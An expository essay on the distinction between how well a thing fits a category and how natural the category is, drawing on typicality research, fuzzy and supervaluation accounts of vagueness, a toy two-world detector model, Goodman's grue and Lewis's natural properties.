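# How natural a category is and how well a thing fits it

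## What is the difference between fitting a category and the category being natural?

It is easy to confuse how well a thing fits a category with how natural the category is. Most people would probably say that a Chihuahua fits the category "dog" less well than a Labrador does. The category itself is natural if it marks a real division among animals, one that would exist even if nobody had ever drawn it. Checking this requires looking beyond the Chihuahua to see how much dogs have in common and whether any animals fall between dogs and the rest.

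A thing's *match* is how well it fits a concept, as scored by a person or a machine. A category's *naturalness* is how far the category as a whole follows a division that exists in the world, rather than grouping things arbitrarily.

### Match, membership and rules

A *detector* is anything that takes a thing as input and returns a match score, such as a person giving ratings from one to seven, a laboratory test, or a single unit in a neural network. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes a neural network that classifies photographs of plants. Its middle layers extract features from the image, and its last layer produces a score for each class, which the network converts into a probability. Each score measures how well the photograph matches one concept, and the class with the highest probability usually becomes the label.

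Match differs slightly from *membership*, which is whether, or to what degree, something belongs to a category. A Chihuahua can be a poor example of a dog (psychologists would say that it has low typicality) and still be fully a dog. Some theorists treat membership itself as a matter of degree. Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, proposed a function that assigns every object a grade of membership between zero and one. He gave the class of animals as a case that needs such grades, because it clearly includes dogs and horses and clearly excludes rocks, but the status of starfish and bacteria is ambiguous. Zoologists agree that starfish are animals, however, so a middling grade may reflect what the grader knows, or how loosely people use the word, rather than a fact about the organism.

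Concepts at the other extreme come with a rule. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, treats a definition as a function that takes a set of properties and returns a verdict, and gives an example from his own jury service in London. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, the jury had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that somebody had previously stolen it, and that the accused knew this. A rule that settles every case is a *sharp boundary*, whether or not it matches a division in the world. Legislatures write such rules because courts need verdicts, and courts would need them just as much if knowing that goods were stolen differed only by degree from suspecting it.

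### Naturalness and gaps

A *natural kind* is a category whose members share many properties for a reason found in the world, so that knowledge of some members extends to others. The members of an *arbitrary category* share little beyond having been grouped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives all samples of zinc as an example of a natural grouping, and Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar as an example of an arbitrary one. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, makes a subtler comparison between "dog" and "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Knowing that something is a dog lets one guess about its teeth, diet and offspring, while knowing that it belongs to the round and green things lets one predict nothing further about it.

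A category can have orderly, repeatable match scores without being natural. For example, a Granny Smith fits "round and green" very well, a lime a little less well, and a brick not at all, and two people would mostly agree on those scores.

A category can rest on human convention and still be natural. Khalidi points out that marriage is conventional, yet in many societies married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, none of which anyone uses to decide who is married. On this usage, a category is not natural if its members are "united in name only", and the members of many man-made categories have more in common than that.

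Researchers disagree about what "natural" means. Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist, has proposed criteria of naturalness that concern how a mind organises its concepts. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, reply that naturalness has traditionally been about how the world is structured, and that Gärdenfors's criteria describe a mind's economy, which they suggest calling "cognitive sparseness". The traditional sense is the useful one here, because defining naturalness by reference to the mind would blur the distinction between a category being natural and a thing fitting it.

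To say where the world divides, we need a way to lay things out. A *feature space* does this by describing things with chosen measurements, so that similar things lie close together. If the measurements are weight and ear length, every animal is a point on a sheet of graph paper. The same idea works with a thousand measurements, though nobody can draw it. A *gap* is a region between categories in which few or no actual things lie. The clearest example is in chemistry. A chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no atom can lie between them, since a nucleus can't have 17 and a half protons.

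Some philosophers require natural kinds to have gaps between them, because where one kind shades smoothly into another, people must have drawn the line. John Locke made a similar argument in 1690. He held that genuine species would have gaps between them, but that observation showed only smooth gradations, so the species people name must be conventional. Others, such as John Dupré, deny that natural kinds have to be distinct in this way. A gap is therefore best treated as one sign of naturalness rather than a requirement.

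### Why one number cannot be both

Match depends on a thing and a concept, as in match(Chihuahua, dog), while naturalness depends on a concept and a world, as in naturalness(dog, the animals there are). Replacing the Chihuahua with a Labrador changes the match but not the naturalness of "dog". If the world were full of creatures at every step between dogs and cats, the Chihuahua would be exactly as dog-like as before, but "dog" would be a much less natural category because it would mark a less clear division. Each quantity can change while the other stays fixed, so a single number can't measure both.

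One objection is that some concepts, such as "tall", seem to make the match score depend on the population, since a man who is tall in one country may be unremarkable in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* spells out such concepts in full, as in "tall for an eighteenth-century French man". The comparison group is then part of the concept, so match again depends only on the thing and the concept. Alternatively, one can leave the group out of the concept and make the population a third input to match. Even then, match differs from naturalness because it needs a particular thing to score.

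The argument from form doesn't settle whether one quantity can be inferred from the other. Height applies to a person and average height to a population, so they differ in form, but anyone with a list of heights can work out the average. Perhaps naturalness can likewise be computed from enough match scores.

### One detector in two worlds

A small example shows what would be involved. Suppose that everything in a simple world has a single measurement, x, so that the feature space is a line. In world A the measurements form two equal bell curves, centred on 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. In world B they run evenly from −3 to 13. The same detector operates in both:

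match(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 5)))

This S-shaped curve is 0.5 at x = 5, close to 0 well below that and close to 1 well above it. A thing at x = 7 gets 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, in both world A and world B, because the formula doesn't depend on any other thing.

In world B, 12.5% of things lie between 4 and 6, the range around the detector's midpoint, because that range covers 2 of the 16 units. In world A, only about 0.003% do, because a thing in that range is at least four standard deviations from the centre of its own curve. Moving the dividing line from 4 to 6 therefore reclassifies almost nothing in world A, but one thing in eight in world B.

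Next, make the detector five times steeper by putting a 5 in front of the bracket:

match(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(x − 5)))

The detector's scores move closer to 0 and 1. A thing at 5.5 used to score 0.62 and now scores 0.92, while one at 4.5 drops from 0.38 to 0.08. Neither world has changed. World B still has 12.5% of its contents between 4 and 6, but the detector now gives most of them confident scores.

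An observer who saw only the scores could not tell which world they came from by counting the middling ones, say those between 0.1 and 0.9, because a shortage of them may come from a gap in the world or from a steep detector. With the original detector, middling scores make up about 27% of scores in world B and only 0.25% in world A. The steeper detector cuts the figure in world B to 5.5%, and one 110 times as steep as the original cuts it to 0.25%, the same as in world A.

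If the observer knows the detector's formula, she can work back from a score to the value of x that produced it. Under the original detector, for example, only x = 7 gives a score of 0.88. With scores from a fair sample of things, she can reconstruct the whole distribution and see whether there is a gap. So the inference is possible, but it requires knowing how the detector works and how the things were chosen, and the scores contain neither.

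World A has only a gap between its two groups. Whether those groups are natural kinds depends on whether you can infer anything else about a thing from its group, and one measurement cannot show that.

### Two meanings of "crisp"

Much of the confusion comes from words like "crisp" and "clear-cut", which people use both for a rule that settles every case and for a world with no intermediate cases. Either can occur without the other.

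| | Gap in the world | No gap in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Sharp boundary** | chemical element | heavier than 5 kg |
| **No sharp boundary** | dog versus cat | tall |

Chemical elements are natural categories that atoms fit clearly. The number of protons determines which element an atom is, and because that number is always whole, no atom falls between two elements. "Heavier than 5 kg" has an equally exact rule, but objects of 4.99 and 5.01 kg are fairly common and don't differ in any other way that matters. Scales can detect this category almost perfectly even though it is of no interest, so a detector's accuracy is not enough to show that its category is real.

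With dogs and cats it is the other way round. Ordinary speakers have no rule that would settle every conceivable creature between the two, and if someone bred a continuous series of intermediates they would not know where to stop saying "dog". They never need to know, because no such animals exist. The gap does the work that a definition would otherwise have to do. (It is a gap between dogs and cats only. Dogs and wolves interbreed, and a category can have open space on one side and none on the other.)

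"Tall" has no sharp boundary. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no further measuring would settle it. Égré compares two models of the word. In the first, everyone above a fixed height is tall and everyone below it is not. In the second, the threshold varies, following a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and a person's fit is the probability that their height exceeds the threshold. The resulting scores form an S-shaped curve, with 0.16 for someone of 175 cm and 0.84 for someone of 185 cm. Replacing the second model with the first would give "tall" a sharp boundary without changing anyone's height.

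*Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) reports that the pooled heights of women and men in their twenties in a US health survey form a single hump, although statistics textbooks have often said that height has a gap, or at least a dip, between the sexes. Two equal bell curves with the same spread produce two humps only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If they are closer, both curves are bending downwards at the midpoint, so their sum has its peak there. The centres in world A are ten standard deviations apart. Men in the survey averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, a difference of 5.2 inches, but two humps would have required about 6.1. Women and men differ in a great many respects even though their heights show no gap, so a missing gap may mean only that somebody chose the wrong measurement.

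### The birds and the glow

Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates the distinction in a short online essay, *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*. He imagines a space with a dimension for every property a thing can have, so that each robin is a single point. He then plots every bird that exists, with distances that match, as closely as possible, how similar people find them. Robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight clusters near the middle, with birds of prey in a cluster close by and penguins and ostriches further out.

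Yudkowsky lays the mental category "bird" over this map as a glow. The glow is brightest around the robins and dimmer around the penguins, and it does not reach Abraham Lincoln, who is far away on the map. In the terms used above, the brightness at a point is the match, and naturalness depends on how the points are arranged. Yudkowsky holds that the arrangement came first and that people formed the category by observing it, which is why the glow roughly overlays the birds. He also thinks that a cluster may have no exact definition, as in the dog-and-cat cell of the table, because almost any simple rule will have an exception somewhere. The penguin, for example, is an exception to "feathered flying things".

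The picture helps explain why the confusion is so common. For a category like "bird", the bright regions and the crowded regions largely coincide, so a person can infer one from the other for years without making a mistake. But they don't have to coincide. We can draw an equally smooth glow over "round and green", or over the upper half of world B, where the points are spread evenly and the light fades across an area as full of things as any other.

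One weakness of Yudkowsky's map is that it spaces birds by *perceived* similarity, so its distances already depend on human judgement, although it is supposed to show the world without the mind. Scholz and Vosgerau recount that Gärdenfors saw this danger for his own theory in 1990. If people can choose the space, they can choose one in which their favourite properties count as natural. Even "cat-or-electron" might form a tidy cluster if the measurements were chosen perversely enough.

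## Does graded fit show that a category has no real boundary?

The glow in Yudkowsky's picture fades gradually from the robin to the penguin. Psychologists began measuring this kind of fading in the 1970s, and many took it as evidence that everyday categories have no clear edge. Whether they were right depends on what "edge" means, because graded ratings could in principle be evidence against either a sharp boundary or a gap.

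### Ratings and votes

Rosch and Mervis reported in 1975 that people can reliably rate how well a member of a category fits their idea of what the category's name means. Most English speakers rate robins as more typical birds than penguins. Hampton (2007) reports in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* that people also process items rated as typical faster, learn them more quickly and remember them better. To explain typicality, Rosch proposed that a concept centres on a *prototype*, an idealised member with all the features that tend to go together. An item's typicality then depends on how many of those features it has and how much each one matters.

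Rating scales encourage people to make fine distinctions, so a yes-or-no question is a tougher test of whether categories lack a boundary. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the second. The students answered again in a second session, and 24 others rated how typical each item was. Nearly everyone accepted that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, and they gave the same answers both times. For moderately typical items, such as bookends as furniture, the students disagreed with each other and often changed their answers between sessions. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, in Zadeh's sense, with no clear boundary between members and nonmembers.

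Split votes are hard to interpret. If 60% of people call chess a sport, as in an example of Hampton's, 60% may firmly believe it, or each person may be undecided and lean slightly towards yes. McCloskey and Glucksberg's second session showed that people changed their own answers less often than they disagreed with one another, so split votes contain both settled differences of opinion and real indecision. These are facts about the voters, and we can't infer from them what sort of things exist between furniture and everything else.

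### Some odd numbers seem odder than others

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's rating experiment with sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable, and added four categories whose membership is exact: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People gave graded ratings for all eight. In a second experiment, people were faster to confirm that an item belonged to its category when it was a "better" example, even when the category was exact.

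To check whether the participants thought that oddness comes in degrees, Armstrong and her colleagues asked a new group whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. This group judged that membership in "odd number" and the other exact categories is not, but then still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

A whole number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder of one, and no whole number is slightly odd. So people can give graded ratings to a category with a sharp boundary, and graded ratings alone cannot show that membership comes in degrees. Psychologists had often inferred that it does from such ratings. But the example of odd numbers doesn't show that "fruit" or "sport" has a hidden rule for membership. In a study published in 1979, Hampton interviewed people at length about eight everyday categories. Only half the categories had any feature that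 every member needed, and people could not pick out which features those were.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a concept may have two parts, one that settles membership and another that people use to recognise instances quickly. For example, a grandmother is the mother of a parent, but a typical one has white hair, a rocking chair and a habit of baking cookies. Ratings would then reflect the part used for quick recognition, whether or not the concept also has a rule for membership.

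People make mistakes even about exact categories, so the yes-or-no decisions that McCloskey and Glucksberg collected may not be good evidence of fuzzy membership either. Lupyan (2013), in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms*, found that some educated adults classify 798 as odd, and that people often say scalene triangles, whose three sides all differ in length, are not triangles. They made these errors without time pressure, and even when they could state the full rule. A sizeable minority thought that 400 is more even than 798. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's news article on the study, *Even or odd*, suggests that people misjudge 798 because most of its digits are odd.

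Disagreement over membership therefore doesn't prove that a category has no real boundary either. Anyone can settle whether 798 is even by dividing by two, but no similar procedure settles whether bookends are furniture. We know this from arithmetic and from how people use the word "furniture", and couldn't learn it from a table of votes alone.

### Are typicality and membership the same thing?

If people rate odd numbers by degrees while knowing that oddness has none, then typicality and membership might be different things in every category. Osherson and Smith (1997), in *On typicality and vagueness*, argue that they are. Write M for degree of membership, which runs from 0 to 1, and T for typicality. Robins and penguins are both indisputably birds, but robins are more typical:

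M(robin, bird) = M(penguin, bird) = 1

T(robin, bird) > T(penguin, bird)

T and M must be different functions, and Osherson and Smith infer that they come from different mental processes. They also argue that typicality has no upper limit, whereas membership cannot exceed 1. A perfect red apple is a better example of "red apple" than of "apple", and if it is also round and shiny, it is an even better example of "round shiny red apple". Likewise, a bully who becomes more aggressive becomes a more typical bully, with no obvious limit.

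Kamp and Partee (1995), in *Prototype theory and compositionality*, reach a similar conclusion using logic. In Zadeh's fuzzy logic, the truth value of "A and B" is the lower of the values of A and B. If a man is tall to degree 0.5, he is also not tall to degree 0.5, so "he is tall and not tall" is half true, although it looks like a contradiction. Kamp and Partee instead use *supervaluation*, which leaves borderline cases undecided and considers every permissible way of drawing the line through them. No way of drawing it puts the man on both sides, so the contradiction is false.

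A borderline case's degree of membership is then the share of permissible boundaries that include it. Suppose the boundary for "tall" can be drawn anywhere from 170 to 180 cm. A man of 172 cm is tall on a fifth of the possible boundaries, so he is tall to degree 0.2. Every clear member gets exactly 1. Robins and penguins are both clearly birds, so this method gives them the same degree, and typicality needs another explanation.

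Hampton replies that two measures can behave differently and still depend on one underlying quantity. His best example is the piano. The top two notes are both clearly "high", and one is higher than the other, yet the frequency of the note determines both facts. In his *threshold model*, the underlying quantity is an item's similarity to the concept:

T = t(sim)

M = m(sim)

Neither function ever falls as similarity increases. Typicality can keep on rising, while membership starts at 0, climbs through a border region and levels off at 1. Hampton gives one formula that behaves in this way. If S is similarity and the border region runs from L to H, then:

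- M = 0 when S is below L
- M = 2[(S − L)/(H − L)]² in the lower half of the region
- M = 1 − 2[(H − S)/(H − L)]² in the upper half
- M = 1 when S is above H

Suppose the border region for "bird" runs from 4 to 6 on some scale of similarity, and penguins score 7 and robins 9. Both score above the border region, so both are fully birds, though robins are more typical. A creature that scored 5.5 would be a bird to degree 0.875. The formula has to reach exactly 0 and 1. Otherwise a mountain would be furniture to some tiny degree, just because both are physical objects.

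Each adjective added to "apple" creates a new concept, so a single concept may still have a best possible example. Bullies are different because people judge them partly by how close they come to an ideal, and Hampton lets closeness to an ideal count alongside similarity.

Hampton also objects to Kamp and Partee. Any permissible line for "tall" must respect people's heights, but no single measurement orders the borderline cases of "fruit". People still rank tomatoes and avocados above pumpkins and olives, and Hampton thinks that only similarity could produce such an order. But Douven, Wenmackers and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Graded Membership*, read Kamp and Partee as already requiring each line to respect similarity to the prototype. If so, both sides agree that similarity orders the borderline cases, and the dispute is narrower than their conclusions suggest.

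If clear members form a definite region, people should be more consistent in judging whether something is *clearly* a member than whether it is a member at all. Hampton and his co-workers tested this in 2012 and found no difference, although separating clear answers from uncertain ones did make people more consistent in a comparison task with general-knowledge statements. The boundary around the clear members therefore seems as blurred as the boundary of the category.

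### How well the threshold model fits

The model makes a testable prediction. An item that people rate as more typical should never get a smaller share of yes votes than one they rate as less typical. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, checked this against McCloskey and Glucksberg's published results for 482 items in 17 categories. After adjusting for differences between the lists, he fitted the equation

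z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality

where z is the share of yes votes, rescaled so that an S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. The ratings ran from 1 to 10. An item with a typicality of 3 should get about 12% of the votes, one with 5.1 should get half, and one with 8 should get 95%.

Typicality accounted for about 86% of the variation in votes. That figure is high partly because the lists included absurd items, such as a car as an animal, whose votes anybody could predict. But for the 324 items that received between 5% and 95% of the votes, the correlation between predicted and actual votes was still 0.85. Typicality predicted votes best for birds and worst for fish and for animals in general.

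Thirty-six items were well off the curve. Among them, whales, porpoises and seals got fewer votes as fish than their typicality predicted, and tomatoes and olives got more votes as fruit. In a follow-up, 20 students said which items were members "only technically speaking" and which were technically not members. Their answers helped predict the votes on birds, fish, insects and animals, but not on clothing, furniture or vehicles. People apparently use some biology when they decide whether a whale is a fish, and go more by appearance when they rate how fish-like it is.

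The psychologist Lance Rips had tried to separate the two judgements with a more extreme example. He described a bird-like creature that hazardous chemicals turned into something like an insect. People judged it more similar to an insect, but more likely to be a bird. Hampton objects that each participant answered all the questions about a story at once, and may have felt that different questions called for different answers. But he accepts that such made-up cases may break the usual link between typicality and membership.

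My reading of this evidence would be too generous if it made the threshold model a theory of the world's divisions.

Hampton says he isn't trying to settle whether vagueness lies in the world or only in concepts and words. In his model, similarity means how well a thing matches a concept in somebody's head. If he is right, people judge both typicality and membership by that match. If Osherson and Smith are right, people have a separate sense of membership, but that sense could still follow a rule like the one for stolen goods, which marks no gap in the world.

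### Diet foods and shades of turquoise

People also give graded ratings to members of categories that don't seem natural. In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied *goal-derived categories*, categories that people put together for a purpose, such as things to eat on a diet. Celery and plain yoghurt have little in common except that both suit someone trying to lose weight. People still rate some diet foods as better examples than others, much as they do with birds.

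However, the ratings had different sources in ordinary and goal-derived categories. Barsalou found that in ordinary categories, such as birds and furniture, an item's typicality depended partly on how much it resembled the other members. In goal-derived categories, this resemblance made little difference. Typicality depended instead on how close an item came to an ideal, such as having no calories, and how often people had met it as a member of the category.

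This has limits as a way to tell the two sorts of category apart. Ideals matter for ordinary categories too. Hampton notes that Barsalou found that effectiveness influenced the typicality of vehicles and weapons. More importantly, one can't tell from the ratings alone whether they follow resemblance or an ideal. Someone has to measure how much the members resemble each other, which means studying the things themselves rather than how well they fit the category.

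Colours are a purer case of gradation, since a paint mixer can produce any shade between blue and green. Douven and colleagues tested whether Kamp and Partee's account could predict people's judgements of how blue such shades are. They used a colour space, a feature space whose dimensions are hue, brightness and saturation. In three experiments, they located the regions of typical blue and typical green and asked people to judge the shades between them.

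Roughly, the prediction comes from pairing every typical blue with every typical green and dividing the space halfway between the two points in each pair. Because there are many typical blues and greens, the dividing lines fall in slightly different places and together form a thick border. A shade's degree of blueness is the share of divisions that put it on the blue side. The judgements supported the account.

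Douven and his co-authors needed only the shape of the space and the location of the typical colours to make these predictions. The predictions did not depend on how many blue, green or turquoise things exist, so their success is no evidence for or against a gap between blue and green. We know that shades run continuously from blue to green because we can make the shades in between, and the graded judgements give no further evidence of this.

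### Do people treat animals as all-or-none?

Asking about membership more carefully might reveal a difference between natural and man-made categories. Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, asked 19 students to rate typicality and membership separately. The scale had an absolute answer at each end ("not at all a bird" and "completely a bird") and seven graded steps between them. He expected people to treat one of the categories, "female", as all-or-none, and about 80% of the membership answers for it were absolute. People gave more graded answers for animals than for "female", and still more for artifacts.

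The share of graded answers varied a good deal between items. It was under 10% when students were asked whether a hummingbird is a bird, but 40% for penguins. This is a problem for Osherson and Smith's argument, which assumes that everybody regards a penguin as fully a bird. However, Kalish could not rule out that some students went on rating typicality when he had asked about membership.

His second study avoided rating scales. Twenty students read about two people who come across a strange animal and disagree about whether it is, say, a lizard. The students judged whether some fact would prove one of the two people wrong, or whether both could reasonably hold their view. For dogs, 20% thought people could legitimately disagree, and for lizards 42% did. The students accepted disagreement about both animals and artifacts more often than about exact categories such as squares.

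In pilot interviews, many people who accepted such disputes said the two people might be using different criteria, such as an animal's appearance and its biology. Each criterion could give a definite answer, but a group using a mix of criteria would still give graded responses.

Diesendruck and Gelman (1999), in *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership*, addressed a different concern, that the animals in such studies might simply be more typical than the artifacts. They found that people made more all-or-none judgements about animals than about artifacts at almost every level of typicality. Malt suggests that this difference arises partly because some artifact categories themselves seem to lack clear boundaries, which can make it unclear whether a television, for example, is furniture or an electrical appliance.

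The difference between animals and artifacts is therefore fairly well supported, though it is one of degree. It would be useful if people gave all-or-none answers *because* a category is natural. The usual explanation for such a link is *essentialism*, the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. Verges (2005) found that people who see membership in a category as a matter of fact also tend to judge membership as all-or-none. She also tried to change how objective a category seemed, but her experiments did not establish that seeming objectivity causes all-or-none judgements.

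Essentialist beliefs can also be wrong. *Childhood essentialism* (2025), a research overview, describes how these beliefs lead people to treat categories such as "woman" and "Black" as strong predictors of what individuals are like and can do, and links them to stereotyping and prejudice. An all-or-none judgement is therefore evidence that people believe in a deep division, but that belief may be mistaken.

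People don't always apply such beliefs to animals either. Hampton told participants about an animal that was born to two zebras but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra.

### Would a finer feature of the ratings do better?

People rate some odd numbers, birds and diet foods as better examples of their category than others. Odd numbers are an exact category, birds are a natural one, and diet foods are grouped for people's convenience. Graded ratings alone therefore don't show how natural a category is, though some detail of the ratings might.

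One candidate is how often people hedge. In Hampton's 1998 follow-up, the students could call an item clearly a member, clearly not a member, or one of the two "technical" options. Adding the two clear answers together gives the following shares:

| Category | Clear answers |
|---|---|
| Bird | 92% |
| Insect | 90% |
| Fruit | 86% |
| Vegetable | 86% |
| Furniture | 79% |
| Fish | 73% |
| Clothing | 73% |
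| Vehicle | 70% |

Birds and insects have the highest shares, as one might expect. But the share for fish is no higher than for clothing and well below that for vegetables, which are a culinary category. The low share for fish partly reflects gaps in the students' knowledge. Sharks and seahorses were among the items that some students called members only technically and others called technically not members, although both are fish. The shares also depend on which items are listed, since an experimenter can raise any share by adding absurd items.

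A break in the ratings is more promising evidence of a real boundary. When Hampton plotted the results for birds, he found a clear separation between birds and non-birds in both typicality and votes, with few items in the middle. A real gap between birds and other things would produce this pattern, and birds are in fact a distinct biological class. But researchers chose the words on the list, so the items weren't a fair sample of creatures. Leaving out penguins, bats and pterodactyls would widen the break, and listing only jockeys and basketball players would create a similar break for "tall".

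A third approach is to ask people about things that don't exist. Hampton and his colleagues described a building whose features changed step by step from those of a church to those of an art gallery. As people became less willing to call it a church, they became more willing to call it a gallery, and the probabilities of the two answers added up to about one. But when a creature combined features of two animals, people were reluctant to put it in either category. They seem to expect a gap between kinds of animal but not between kinds of building. These judgments are closer to a measure of naturalness than typicality ratings are, because they concern what lies between two categories, but they measure people's expectations, which may be wrong.

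There is also evidence that typicality ratings can fail to reflect a visible gap. Hampton describes experiments in which Rips and Collins showed people graphs of populations with two separate peaks. The heights of a group of schoolchildren and their fathers would form such a population, with few people in between. Participants rated someone of average height as more typical of the whole group than someone at either peak, because they judged typicality by distance from the average. When asked instead how likely a person of a given height was to belong to the group, they favoured the peaks, because they used the graph's record of how many people there were at each height.

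## What could make one category more natural than another?

Ratings can fail to show a gap, as they did when people called an average height typical of a population whose heights had two peaks. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman constructed a harder case, a category that almost everyone finds absurd but that fits the existing evidence exactly as well as a familiar one does.

### Green and grue

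A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and it is also grue because someone examined it before that date. A detector for "green" and a detector for "grue" would therefore give each of those emeralds the same score.

The two categories lead to different predictions. Someone who concludes from past emeralds that all emeralds are green expects the first one dug up in 2100 to be green, while someone who concludes that they are all grue expects it to be blue. (The second person thinks the emeralds still underground have been blue all along, so no emerald has to change colour.) Both have the same evidence, but nearly everyone thinks only the first is reasoning well.

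With the two bell curves described earlier, an observer who knew the detector's formula and had a fair sample of things could work out the gap from the match scores. Nobody can take a fair sample before 2100 to decide between green and grue, because every emerald in it will have been examined before 2100.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen". A thing is bleen if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before t, and otherwise bleen". To them, "green" would seem contrived, because its definition mentions a date. Scholz and Vosgerau conclude that the simplicity of a word can't solve the problem, because simplicity depends on the language one starts from.

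The puzzle doesn't depend on dates either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* pairs grue with an arithmetical example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. "x quus y" equals x + y when the sum is less than 57, and equals 5 otherwise. If a child's sums have all come to less than 57, the child's answers fit "plus" and "quus" equally well.

Goodman's own solution was that people rely on "green" because it is *entrenched*, meaning it has a long record of use in successful generalisations, while "grue" has none. Gärdenfors objects that this does little more than name the problem, since Goodman gave no constructive way to determine which concepts are entrenched. Goodman's solution also makes the difference depend entirely on detectors, in this case the people who have done the classifying. A community with a long history of saying "grue" would be just as entitled to its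 prediction, and nothing about emeralds would count against it until 2100.

### Lewis's perfectly natural properties

David Lewis, an American philosopher, thought that the world itself makes some categories more natural than others. In a 1983 paper, he proposed that some properties are *perfectly natural*. A list of which things have each of these properties would describe the world completely, but only if it included all of the properties. Lewis looked to physics to find them. Having negative charge is a plausible candidate, but nobody will be able to list them all until physicists have a final theory.

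Other properties are natural to some degree. On Lewis's account, one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supposes adjacency and charge to be perfectly natural. Write A(x, y) for "x is adjacent to y" and C(x) for "x is charged". Then "adjacent to something charged" is

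∃y [A(x, y) ∧ C(y)]

and "adjacent to an uncharged thing that is adjacent to something charged" is

∃y [A(x, y) ∧ ¬C(y) ∧ ∃z (A(y, z) ∧ C(z))]

The second formula is longer, so the second property is less natural. This also handles the case of people who grew up saying "grue". The words they use don't affect how natural a property is, because the length of a definition is always measured in one particular vocabulary, whose basic words all name perfectly natural properties.

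Naturalness in this sense does not depend on detectors. If one property is more natural than another, it would still be so if intelligent life had never existed. Lewis rejected the idea that a property could be natural because human minds happen to represent it, which he called a "psychologistic" theory. The disadvantage is that nobody can calculate Lewis's naturalness for any everyday category, because nobody has the necessary vocabulary or definitions.

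Lewis's naturalness also differs from the kind that depends on gaps. Lewis held that a property is natural or unnatural absolutely, not relative to a possible world. If the world filled up with creatures at every step between dogs and cats, the definition of "dog" would not get longer, so in Lewis's sense "dog" would be just as natural.

Two properties can apply to exactly the same things and still differ in naturalness. Being charged seems more natural than being charged and not a talking donkey, but the same things have both properties because there are no talking donkeys. Even complete information about which existing things have each property therefore couldn't reveal the difference. One can avoid this problem by scoring the group of things instead of the property, and giving the group the naturalness of its most natural description, but that requires knowing how natural the descriptions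 are.

The philosopher Theodore Sider raised an influential objection in 1995. Many of the properties that people care about may have only infinite definitions in terms of perfectly natural ones. A definition of "green" in the language of particle physics, for instance, might have to list every arrangement of particles that counts as green, and the list might never end. The definition of "grue" would be infinite too, and adding a clause about a date to an endless definition doesn't make it any longer. Lewis's measure would therefore count green and grue as equally natural, when this is the pair it most needs to distinguish.

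Sider later became more hopeful about finite definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*, he suggested in 2011 that naturalness may depend not only on the length of a property's definition but also on whether the property appears in simple and powerful generalisations. Naturalness would then depend on how the world happens to be, since a generalisation that holds in one world may fail in another. In 2022 the philosopher Gómez Sánchez argued that length can rank properties wrongly even when their definitions are finite. She holds that being in pain is more natural than certain properties with strictly simpler definitions. Many philosophers still use length of definition as a rough guide, and it explains why "charged and not part of a fish" seems less natural than "charged".

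### Spread and scatter

In 2001 Lewis described a model that doesn't involve definitions, in which two things make a property less natural. *Spread* is the greatest dissimilarity between any two of the property's instances. *Scatter* is how much things that lack the property are mixed in among things that have it.

Suppose ten pebbles weigh 1 gram, 2 grams and so on up to 10. The group from 1 to 4 grams has a spread of 3, with no outsiders among its members. The group of just the 1-gram and 4-gram pebbles also has a spread of 3, but it has more scatter because two outsiders fall between them. The group from 1 to 8 grams has no scatter but a spread of 7. The group of the 1-gram, 5-gram and 10-gram pebbles does badly on both measures, with a spread of 9 and seven outsiders in between.

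Grue does badly too. It includes green things and blue things, which are far apart in colour. Many things that are not grue are mixed in among them, such as the blue sapphires that jewellers have already examined.

However, a category can have little spread and no scatter and still be arbitrary. In world A, which has one group of things centred on 0 and another centred on 10, "below 5" takes in the whole of the lower group, while "below 0" cuts that group in half where it is densest. Yet "below 0" has the smaller spread, and neither category has any outsiders among its members, so "below 0" is more natural by these measures. A category with a single member would do better still. Lewis denied that naturalness depends only on spread and scatter, and this example shows that something else must matter.

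The model also requires a measure of dissimilarity. Pebbles can be compared by weighing them, so the spread of a group doesn't depend on how well anyone thinks they fit a concept. If the distances come from people's judgments of how alike two things are, those judgments partly determine what counts as natural.

### Convex regions

Gärdenfors starts from such judgments. In his theory, a mind represents things as points in a feature space, and a natural property corresponds to a *convex* region of that space. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because a straight line from one tip to the other leaves the shape.

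His standard example is the colour space described earlier. Researchers can construct it by asking people how similar pairs of colour patches look and arranging the patches so that the distances between them match the answers as closely as possible. The shades that people call green form a convex region, which means that any shade between two green shades is also green.

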